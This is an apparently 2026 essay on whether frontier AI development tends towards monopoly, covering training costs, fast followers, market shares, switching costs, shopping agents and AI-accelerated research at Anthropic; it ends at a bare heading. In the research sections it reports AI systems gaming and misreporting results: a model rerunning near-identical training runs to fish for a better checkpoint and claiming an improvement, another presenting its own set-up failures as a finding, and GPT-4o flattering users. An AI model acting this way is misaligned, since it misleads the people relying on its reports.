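Whether AI is a natural monopoly depends on how one firm's total cost compares with that of two or more. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, and two firms would produce amounts Q₁ and Q₂ that add up to Q, the condition for a natural monopoly is:

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Economists call costs subadditive if one firm can produce a given output for less than several firms could, however they divide it. Goldstein and Salib use round figures of $1 billion to train a leading model and $5 billion to run it for its users. One developer would then spend $6 billion. If two developers each trained a model and served half the users, they would spend $3.5 billion each, or $7 billion in total.

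Costs are subadditive in this example, but a rival could still survive. Costs would be subadditive even if training cost only $1,000, because a second developer would have to repeat the expense. Whether a rival can survive depends on how large that repeated expense is compared with what customers will pay. If the two developers split revenue of $10 billion, each would take in $5 billion and make a profit of $1.5 billion.

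Goldstein and Salib conclude that AI is not a natural monopoly. Their own example meets the strict definition of one, because a second training run raises total costs, but they are right that the waste is small. The second run adds 17% to total costs, and would add only 2% if use grew tenfold while the cost of training stayed the same.

A market can have room for a second firm when the first runs out of capacity. If one factory can't make all the table tennis balls people want, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. Data centres also fill up, so the same argument applies to running AI models. It doesn't apply to training them, because a developer can copy a trained model to any number of data centres for almost nothing.

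### Why rising costs favour a few large developers

Before ChatGPT existed, Narechania (2022) compared machine learning with railways, electricity grids and telephone networks in *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*. He expected the average computing cost of a query to keep falling as a system gained users. He also expected the first company in a market to receive fresh data from its customers before any rival did. He conceded that software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and a grid, but frontier models have since become far more expensive than ordinary software.

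In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek applied the argument to language models when OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly the best. They expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, because average costs fall with use and a single model can serve many industries. They expected intense competition among models behind the frontier, so cheap, slightly weaker models are consistent with their prediction.

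In the example above, training always cost $1 billion. In practice, a larger market makes it worth spending more to have the best model, so costs rise with the market. A standard model of competition, which goes back to the economist Augustin Cournot, shows how much this matters. Suppose *n* equal developers sell similar models, customers spend a total of *R* a year, and each developer decides how much to supply. Competition then leaves all the developers together with 1/*n* of revenue after they have paid to run their models, so each has *R*/*n*² left. A developer that must spend *F* a year on training can survive only if this covers it:

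*R*/*n*² ≥ *F*, or *n* ≤ √(*R*/*F*)

| Customers' annual spending | Annual training cost of each developer | Developers that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $1 billion | 3 |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | 10 |
| $100 billion | $10 billion | 3 |
| $100 billion | $30 billion | 1 |

A tenfold increase in customer spending makes room for ten developers if training costs stay the same, but for no more than three if those costs also rise tenfold. The economist John Sutton described this pattern in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). Industries can stay concentrated however large they become when companies compete by spending on quality or advertising.

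In *Concentrating Intelligence*, a revision of their earlier paper, Korinek and Vipra (2024) also compare the growth of costs and revenue, and say it is unclear which will grow faster. They think rising costs helped cause the takeovers of three start-ups in 2024. In the best-known case, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology.

So far, developers' revenue has kept up with training costs. The cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 a year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and on that trend the largest runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, and OpenAI's annualised revenue is almost four times its total for 2025. But Anthropic's growth has slowed, and OpenAI's revenue has recently been flat.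 If revenue only doubled each year while training costs kept growing at the same rate, a market with room for four developers would have room for three after one year, two after two years and one after three.

Competing also costs more than the final training run, because developers must pay for researchers and for the many experiments and failed attempts that come before it. Outside estimates put OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024 at about $5 billion, with well under half going to the final runs of the models it released. Even the cost of one run is uncertain. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's 2024 draft, cites an estimate of $650 million for Google's Gemini, while their revised paper puts the computing cost of Gemini Ultra at $130 million.

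Anthropic and OpenAI together now take in about $118 billion a year. By the formula, a market that size could support ten developers if each has to spend $1 billion a year on research and training, three at $10 billion, and one at $30 billion. OpenAI's total costs were $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion, so its research budget was probably well above $10 billion. At that level of spending, the market could support two or three developers.

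The formula leaves out several things that help rivals survive. Google and Meta can pay for training from their advertising profits, and investors have covered other developers' losses for years. Goldstein and Salib dispute the formula's assumptions that customers see the models as interchangeable and that every developer has to pay the full cost of reaching the frontier.

### Fast followers

A fast follower matches a leading model months later at much lower cost. Goldstein and Salib's best example is DeepSeek's V3 model of late 2024, which was much better than GPT-4 was in 2023. Its training run cost just over $5 million, compared with more than $100 million for GPT-4. That figure left out DeepSeek's earlier research. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI had such costs too, and that anyone can now train a similar model for about $5 million because DeepSeek has published its methods. Their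 reply is a good one for companies that copy, but a company that wants to take the lead has to pay for its own research.

Goldstein and Salib expect followers to keep up indefinitely, partly because better methods halve the cost of training a model of a given quality every eight months. At that rate, though, a $1 billion training run would still cost $595 million after six months and $125 million after two years. When DeepSeek released V3, 21 months after GPT-4, the trend implied a training cost of about $16 million, three times what DeepSeek reported. Followers must therefore save money in other ways, such as training on the answers of the leader's model and avoiding experiments that have already failed.

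Their other reason is the diminishing returns in the scaling laws. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the compute used in training:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only about 12% higher.

A small difference in error rates can still be worth a lot. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of such tasks, while one that does so 98% of the time completes 13%. Diminishing returns make it easier for followers to come close to the leader, but customers with long or risky tasks may still pay much more for the best model.

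Finally, Goldstein and Salib point out that models differ. Some people prefer Claude's manner to ChatGPT's, and one model may be better at code while another is better at mathematics. Customers may pay for both, even if one is better on average. This is a strong argument against a single winner because it would hold even if rivals stopped catching up on general ability.

### The lag in 2026

Open-weight models are the best test of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were three months behind the best closed ones on average. For January to May 2026, it estimated a lag of four months. The difference in scores was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

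The lag is longer in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity skills by October 2026, and about seven months behind in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Britain's AI Security Institute put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

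Public tests may also understate how far followers lag. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Developers also use new models internally before releasing them, which adds to the true lag.

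Trailing developers are still close enough to limit what the leaders can charge for older abilities. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model so far. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on an independent index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, though Moonshot chose which tests to publish.

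Followers can keep up partly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In July 2026 Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that distillation takes much less compute than training from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but can't make them equal or better. He has a commercial interest in stopping it, since his company sells the outputs that rivals copy. He is probably right that a company can't take the lead by imitation alone, but a follower could copy a leader's abilities and then improve on them through its own training.

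Distillation makes followers dependent on the companies they compete with. If leading developers got better at blocking it, or kept their best models for themselves, followers would probably fall further behind. Followers also need a reason to keep giving their models away. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes that smaller countries pool money and researchers to build a shared open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to preserve competition.

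Even a short lead can earn developers enough money to stay ahead. At Anthropic's current revenue and estimated gross margin of 44%, six months of sales would leave it about $15 billion after the cost of serving customers. That is several times the $1–3 billion that *Sovereign by necessity?* projects a frontier model will cost in late 2027, though Anthropic also has to pay for the rest of its research and earns much of its revenue from cheaper models.

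Frontier models could therefore become a small, expensive part of a large market for mostly cheap models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which a frontier training run costs $18–38 billion by 2030, while a "good enough" model costs about $5 million to replicate. The paper compares frontier models to luxury cars, which only a minority of customers need. One or two companies might be able to afford frontier training runs, but they would have power over the wider economy only if most businesses needed frontier models.

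### Market shares and changes of leader

The lead has changed hands often. Goldstein and Salib count four companies with a plausible claim to the best model within two or three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Korinek and Vipra note that xAI had a model in the top three only 17 months after its founding. When they compared models in November 2024, OpenAI's best model would have won about 55% of direct comparisons with Google's and 58% of those with Anthropic's. In the spring of 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all scored between 155 and 160 on Epoch's index, too close to rank them with confidence.

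Anthropic has also overtaken OpenAI in revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in about $1.4 billion, while OpenAI averaged $3.3 billion a quarter that year.

Estimates of market share differ widely because they measure different things:

| What the share measures | Date | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on generative AI | End of 2023 | OpenAI 39%, Microsoft 30% with OpenAI's models, Google 7% | Korinek and Vipra |
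| Market for running language models | Early 2026 | OpenAI 34%, top four companies 81% | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* |
| AI agents worldwide | May 2026 | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic over 84% together | PPC Land |
| Activity on OpenRouter | July 2026 | Chinese open-weight models about 66% | *Artificial Intelligence* |
| Combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Anthropic 58%, OpenAI 42% | Nolan; Landymore |

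OpenRouter lets programmers choose which model handles each request. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses its data to show how popular Chinese open-weight models have become. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and measuring activity instead of spending gives cheap models more weight. The figure for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks for a user, comes from PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk*, which describes a July 2026 opinion by France's competition authority. The authority got its data from Sensor Tower, a company that measures app use.

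The fall in market concentration since 2023 is clearer than its current level. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, while DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13% in 18 months. The paper also reports that the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which measures concentration by adding up the squares of all companies' percentage shares, fell from 4,558 to about 2,090. Two companies with equal shares would score 5,000, and five would score 2,000.

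*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* calls the result "moderately concentrated", based on the old threshold of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market. American merger guidelines lowered that threshold to 1,800 in 2023, so the market is highly concentrated by the newer standard. *Artificial Intelligence* gives an index of only about 490 for 2025, but that is based on which organisations produced frontier models, not on whose models customers used.

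These figures are good evidence that an early lead in AI does not last by itself. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because many internet platforms also competed before a few won.

### How the internet platforms kept their users

Korinek and Vipra describe a common pattern among the platforms of the early 2000s. A company created a market, others rushed in, and all of them lost money for years. Most then gave up, and the survivors earned monopoly profits. Economies of scale helped, but the survivors also relied on network effects, data and users' habits.

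Social networks have a network effect, as telephones did. A network of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible connections, so growing from 10 members to 20 raises the number from 45 to 190. Facebook benefited from this directly. Microsoft benefited indirectly, because software companies wrote programs for the operating system with the most users, and people bought Windows for the programs. Amazon's shoppers attract sellers, whose products attract more shoppers.

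Default placement means being the option that people get unless they choose another. Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine in browsers and on phones. Its share of searches also gave it data to learn from, such as what people clicked after typing a rare query that a smaller search engine might never have seen. Switching costs are what customers lose by leaving. For example, a company that gives up Microsoft Office has to retrain its staff and convert its files.

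The shares below are approximate and come from court findings and market research. The margins come from the companies' 2024 results and cover all their businesses.

| Company | Position in 2024 | Operating margin | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Windows on about 70% of desktop and laptop computers | 45% | Compatible software, switching costs |
| Google | About 90% of internet searches | 32% | Default placement, data |
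| Meta | Over 3 billion daily users; share disputed | 42% | Network effects |
| Amazon | About 40% of American online shopping | 11% | Sellers, warehouses, membership |

A dominant market share does not guarantee high profits. Amazon's margin in its North American business, which is mostly retail, was only 6%. Meta's market share depends on whether TikTok and YouTube count as competitors. Network effects can also fade, as they did when MySpace's users left for Facebook.

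### User data after reinforcement learning

A ChatGPT user gains almost nothing directly when a stranger joins. An AI model could still have a network effect if each new user's data improved it for everyone, and Narechania's argument depends partly on this effect. Goldstein and Salib reply that user data is now "to a first approximation, irrelevant".

Their reason is that developers have changed how they train models. Until late 2024, progress came mainly from training models to predict more human-written text. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check. Training makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to correct answers. The scarce resources are good problems and virtual environments to practise in, which engineers can build without any users.

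Too much user data can even do harm. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter people, partly because its training gave too much weight to their approval. Korinek and Vipra agree that user data is not the main source of improvement. They cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from users can help companies that are behind if the returns to more data fall quickly enough. *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* (2026) also argues that competition authorities' fears about data are overstated.

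Agents have probably made user data more useful again. A chat rarely reveals whether an answer worked, but when an agent writes software, the user accepts, corrects or discards the code, and a developer can use each response for reinforcement learning. Cursor reported in September 2025 that training on such signals had raised the rate at which programmers accepted its suggestions by 28%. Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025 so that it could train on consumers' chats and coding sessions unless they opted out, which suggests that it sees some value in the data. The French authority also lists usage data among the advantages of established companies, according to PPC Land.

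But the number of users has not predicted who leads. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026, far more than Anthropic had. Yet in July, Anthropic's models ranked at the top of most independent tests and businesses kept paying premium prices for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Moonshot reached third place with far fewer users than either. Data from agents may help improve a particular product, but there is little sign so far that it widens a general lead.

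### Memory, integration and defaults

Unlike training data, an assistant's stored memory of a user's projects, preferences and past conversations makes the assistant more useful only to that user. This memory therefore does little to attract new customers, but it makes existing ones less likely to leave. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) describe a "context flywheel", in which use improves results and better results attract more use.

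The cost of starting again limits the power this creates. Suppose someone who values an hour at $30 would need three hours to give a new assistant the information the old one has stored. Switching would cost them $90, so the old supplier could charge up to $7.50 a month more than an equally good rival before switching paid off within a year. If users could export their assistant's memory in a form other assistants could read, this premium would fall towards zero. The French authority recommends that users be able to move between agents without significant loss. Moure and colleagues favour open protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, that let information move between applications.

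Businesses face larger switching costs. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) argues that many companies depend on one supplier even though several exist, because they have built tools around its model and stored their data nearby. Suppose a company spends $2.2 million a year on a model, the average for Anthropic's large customers, and would have to spend $300,000 rewriting and testing its software to switch suppliers. A rival that is 10% cheaper would save it $220,000 a year, so switching would take about 16 months to pay off. By then both suppliers would have newer models and different prices, so many companies wouldn't switch.

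The same paper notes that companies increasingly use software that can send requests to several models, which makes leaving a supplier cheaper. AI may also lower switching costs in a way no earlier platform could. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economics consultancy Fideres, suggests that models could automatically convert a company's workflows from one supplier's system to another's. A coding agent that cut the $300,000 to $30,000 would shorten the 16 months to less than two.

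AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack* describes models as largely undifferentiated and switching costs as low, but warns that developers could lock businesses in as they move from selling models to selling complete products. This seems the most likely way for a developer to gain lasting power over its customers. A company can replace a model behind its own software in days or weeks, but replacing an agent that runs its accounts and has stored years of decisions would be harder, more like replacing a payroll system.

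Default placement helps companies that can build an assistant into their own widely used products more than it helps OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft puts Copilot into Office, Google puts Gemini into Android, and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp. The French authority concluded that agents are now easy to build but hard to bring to many users, partly because of default placement. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) argues that European rules on access to Android will help determine whether one company dominates consumer AI.

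Being the default assistant has not been decisive so far. ChatGPT had 21.6 million visitors in France in September 2025, more than any other chatbot, although most phones and office computers came with a competitor's product. People who are used to ChatGPT may keep using it, just as people who were used to Google did. But that habit won't protect OpenAI if the default assistants are much more convenient, as they might be if they can already read a person's email and calendar.

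### Agents that choose what people buy

Since mid-2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal AI agents for consumers. These agents could acquire an indirect network effect like Amazon's. Shops would adapt their websites to the agents with the most users, and people would choose the agents that could buy from the most shops. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. The report warns that one company, or a few, could decide which shops people buy from, charge those shops excessive commissions and favour whoever pays.

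Competition between agents may not protect the shops. Suppose a shop earns 30 cents on each dollar of sales before commission, and its customers are split evenly among three agents, with each customer using only one. Each agent can charge the shop a commission of almost 30%, as much as a single agent could, because a shop that refuses loses that agent's customers. Apple and Google both charged large app developers 30% for years, even though people could choose between iPhones and Android phones. The agents might pass some of the money on to users through lower subscription prices, but the shops would be no better off.

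In May 2026, the French authority gave ChatGPT and Gemini 550 shopping questions to test how agents choose sources. On questions about completing a purchase, Gemini consulted the price-comparison site Idealo 87% of the time and the retailer Cdiscount 62.5% of the time, far more often than ChatGPT did. A shop's sales could therefore depend on which agent its customers use. The authority warned that its results were not statistically significant.

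For now, agents have little of this power. Less than 5% of French online shops' traffic comes from agents, though the authority forecasts almost 25% by 2030. Google and OpenAI each launched a technical standard for purchases by agents. Four months after Google's appeared, a scan of more than three million websites found only 26 that used it. In an early trial, Walmart's customers were about a third as likely to complete a purchase inside ChatGPT as after following a link to its website. The Open Markets Institute's warning is plausible if people come to delegate most of their shopping and rarely visit shops' own websites.

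### One winner or a small group

The evidence suggests that a small group of developers will lead the market, with cheaper followers a few months behind. Frontier development is too expensive for a large number of companies to compete. But the forces that led to a single winner among earlier platforms are weak in AI, because users gain little from other people using the same product and no developer has kept a clear lead in quality. Memory, integration and defaults still offer some protection from competitors, but they help several companies at once because each can keep its own customers.

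The published version of Korinek and Vipra's paper, *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), also describes fierce competition among leading developers, and economies of scale that may increase concentration later. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj expect a concentrated market because established companies control the infrastructure that newcomers need. Several companies have that infrastructure, so this is a good reason to expect few winners, but not just one. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (Kshirsagar and Chen, 2026) describes three groups forming: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google by itself. The groups overlap, since Google owns part of Anthropic and Amazon owns part of OpenAI.

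Cloud computing shows that a small group of companies can be stable and profitable. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have 63% of the market, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. Amazon's cloud business still had an operating margin of 35% in 2025. Three or four AI developers could likewise earn high margins without agreeing to keep prices up, if each knew that the others would match a price cut.

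A group of this kind would not give one developer the control described earlier, in which businesses in most industries could not replace its models within a year. Customers of one leading developer could switch to another of similar quality, and open-weight models are ten months behind by even the longest estimate. The exceptions would be companies that had handed whole departments to one supplier's agents, because they would have to replace the agents' records and connections as well as the model.

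The group of leading developers could also shrink. If revenue stopped growing while training costs kept rising, the weakest developers would have to merge or fall behind, and a financial bust would speed this up. Google would be the hardest to force out, since it has its own chips, cloud, models and phone software, and advertising profits to pay for them. A single winner would probably also need a lead that rivals could not close within a few months, which no developer has had since GPT-4.

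## Whether automated AI research could make a lead permanent

A developer can use its AI models to develop better ones, so a small lead could grow even if rivals made no mistakes. Earlier monopolies had nothing quite like this. Standard Oil could spend its profits on more refineries, but its kerosene did not help chemists find better ways to refine oil. AI is probably already speeding up research at Anthropic, though there is little sign so far that this has widened anyone's lead. Even a widening lead would eventually close unless the leader used it to gain something rivals could not copy later, such as control of the chip supply.

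### The feedback loop

Researchers improve a model by thinking of a change to its design or training, testing it in small experiments, and using what works in the next large training run. If the new model can do part of this work, the next round takes less time. Better methods also let the developer run more copies of the model on the same chips, so more research can be done at once.

A method that halves the compute needed for a given result has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic has called such improvements "compute multipliers". A model's capability depends on its training compute times these multipliers.

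The loop speeds up only if better models more than make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. This depends on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Software here means everything that improves a model except more chips, including algorithms and training data. Doubling the total effort makes software four times as good if *r* is 2, but only 1.4 times as good if *r* is 0.5.

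Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, models what happens once AI has automated AI research. It holds compute constant and assumes that the amount of research labour is proportional to the level of software. In a simplified version, if *A* is the level of software:

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(1 − 1/*r*)

Here *c* depends on how much compute the developer has. The 1 in the exponent reflects the extra research that better software can do, and the −1/*r* reflects the difficulty of the ideas that remain.

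Suppose two developers have the same compute and follow the same path, but one is six months behind. The leader's software doubles for the first time after 12 months.

| *r* | Leader's first three doublings | Leader's software relative to the follower's after 12, 24 and 36 months | The lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24 and 48 months | 1.3, 1.2 and 1.1 times | Closes |
| 1 | 12 months each | 1.4 times throughout | Stays constant |
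| 2 | 12, 8.5 and 6 months | 1.5, 1.8 and 4.9 times | Widens |

The follower is exactly six months behind in every row, so a lag measured in months can't show whether the capability gap is widening. When *r* is 2, models six months apart eventually differ greatly in capability.

The trend in the bottom row can't continue for long, because the equation gives infinitely good software after 41 months. Something has to stop it, whether a shortage of chips or a lack of further ideas. If the follower is still in business, it will reach the same limit six months after the leader. A research lead would become permanent only if the leader used those months to secure an advantage of another kind.

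Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, conclude from past improvements in algorithms that *r* could be high enough for the loop to overcome diminishing returns, even without additional chips. But developers' research staff and compute grew together in the past, which makes it hard to tell how much progress more labour alone would have produced.

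### Research speed at Anthropic

The best evidence about the loop comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

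METR estimates that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. This may be because the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to the tests than other developers do.

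METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

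Doubling the pace of progress takes far more than doubling the work of each researcher. Suppose, as Forethought assumes, that compute and software each contributed half of earlier progress. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, research output is proportional to √(labour × compute), so tripling output with the same compute takes nine times as much labour.

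Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on this assessment, estimates that the labour needed today is very roughly ten times the old amount, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees estimate a gain of about twelve times. Their self-reports are weak evidence, since it is hard to know how long a task would have taken without AI, but the two figures are close.

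Code output gives a less dramatic picture. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) calculates that this increase implies researchers' overall output has more than doubled, even though coding is only part of their job. Kwa also works at METR, where some colleagues disagree with the calculation. It assumes that AI writes code as good and as concise as people wrote before.

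Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined as progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to research. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold. AI has very likely sped up Anthropic's research, but it is unclear whether the pace is 1.3 times the old one or 3 times.

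### Forecasts and tests of automated research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier within a week of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) convert the findings into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, which roughly matches METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

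This was a sharp change from August, when Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November.

Their methods give somewhat different dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only simulations that match the 1.7-times speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
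| Extending the recent pace of progress in models' research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

Most of these results depend on data from Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. The forecasters published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. They have previously predicted some developments too early and others too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure later revised to 75%, but that the speed-up at Anthropic came sooner than they expected. Automated AI research in 2027 is a serious possibility, but the date could easily be wrong by several years.

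Direct tests give more reason for doubt. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October 2026, describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a new training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The experiment compared their results with a published technique, unknown to the models, that trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of the published technique's gain, after an adjustment for slower training. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, but reported one after repeating almost identical training runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

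Newer models had probably seen the published paper during training but still did not match its results, so they had trouble carrying out an idea as well as coming up with one. But this was a single task with a demanding standard. Owen and Bye compared the models' results with those of a technique that had worked, and most human attempts to invent a new training method fail too.

Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Against that standard, Fable 5.2 scored 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65%. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to keep their first attempt.

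*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best average in the October round was 65%. GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of the runs in its experiment produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, which would have misled a reader who didn't check the set-up. But the same group now uses AI to make some of its charts, because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try.

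These failures are compatible with METR's estimate, because a model that writes code and runs experiments can make a human researcher much faster even if it can't choose a good question or recognise a bad result. The tasks left to humans are weak links of the kind Jones and Tonetti describe, so research could accelerate sharply once AI can do them too. Epoch AI also tested only models that outsiders can use.

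### Models that developers keep for themselves

The acceleration at Anthropic is clear only in data that include its unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at public models could see one large step, Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Adding more internal models to the data raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Axios reported in November 2026 that both Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than their public ones.

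Keeping a model internal can be worth more than selling access to it. Rivals can't distil a model they can't use, and the developer can keep scarce chips for its own research. If a developer with a million chips cut the share used to serve customers from half to a tenth, the chips available for research would rise from 500,000 to 900,000, an 80% increase.

A developer that withholds its models from sale loses revenue, which few developers can afford. Anthropic, for example, needs its sales to pay for the compute it has already ordered. A more realistic strategy is to sell a model about as good as those of rivals and use a better one internally. Developers would then seem closely matched to customers even if one was far ahead. Google could afford to hold back more than Anthropic or OpenAI, because advertising covers many of its costs.

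A developer that withholds a model is not necessarily following this strategy. The model may be unfinished, too expensive to run for customers or, as many employees told Axios, too dangerous to release. A model that its developer can't control is also less reliable for research.

### Growing to half of the world economy

A company that keeps growing faster than the rest of the world will eventually make up most of the economy. This arithmetic gives the alleged remark about Anthropic as the "only private company" some plausibility. Suppose its revenue, now $68 billion a year, doubles every year while the rest of world output, about $110 trillion, grows by 3%. The two are equal after *t* years, when the company accounts for half of the total:

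$68 billion × 2^*t* = $110 trillion × 1.03^*t*

*t* = ln(110,000 ÷ 68) ÷ ln(2 ÷ 1.03) ≈ 11 years

Small changes to the assumptions have a large effect. At 50% annual growth, it takes 20 years. If revenue doubles in the first year but the growth rate then falls by a fifth each year, to 80%, 64% and so on, revenue reaches about $2.5 trillion after eleven years, less than 2% of the total.

Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, and Anthropic's growth has already slowed. Earlier in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic might slow to the industry's growth rate once it had caught up with OpenAI.

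The calculation also compares output with revenue, not value added. If compute and infrastructure kept taking 58% of Anthropic's revenue, its value added would be at most $58 trillion of the $139 trillion in revenue it would have after eleven doublings. Much of the rest would go to chipmakers, cloud companies and utilities.

Customers would also have to spend about 2,000 times as much with the company, even though the price of machine work would fall as it became plentiful, like the alchemist's gold in Nordhaus's example. A developer that uses 3 gigawatts of electricity today would need over 6,000 if its use grew in step with revenue, more than the world now generates on average. More efficient chips would reduce that figure, perhaps greatly. Even a twentieth of it would be about 300 gigawatts, more than half of average American generation, and rivals would be bidding for the same chips and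 power.

Accelerating growth would be a better reason to take the idea seriously. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) treats it as a route to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If growth accelerates, the country that starts first is growing faster than the others at any given time, so its share of world output increases, as in the bottom row of the first table. Forethought concludes that the leading country could eventually produce more than 99% of world output, but only if it tried hard.

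The essay describes itself as speculative, and it is about countries rather than companies. The leading country could have its own power stations, factories and army, but a company has to buy or rent most of what it needs. It also has to pay taxes, and its suppliers can raise their prices when they see how much it earns. America could therefore outgrow the rest of the world even if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grew no faster than the American economy.

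### Compute, rivals, leaks and factories

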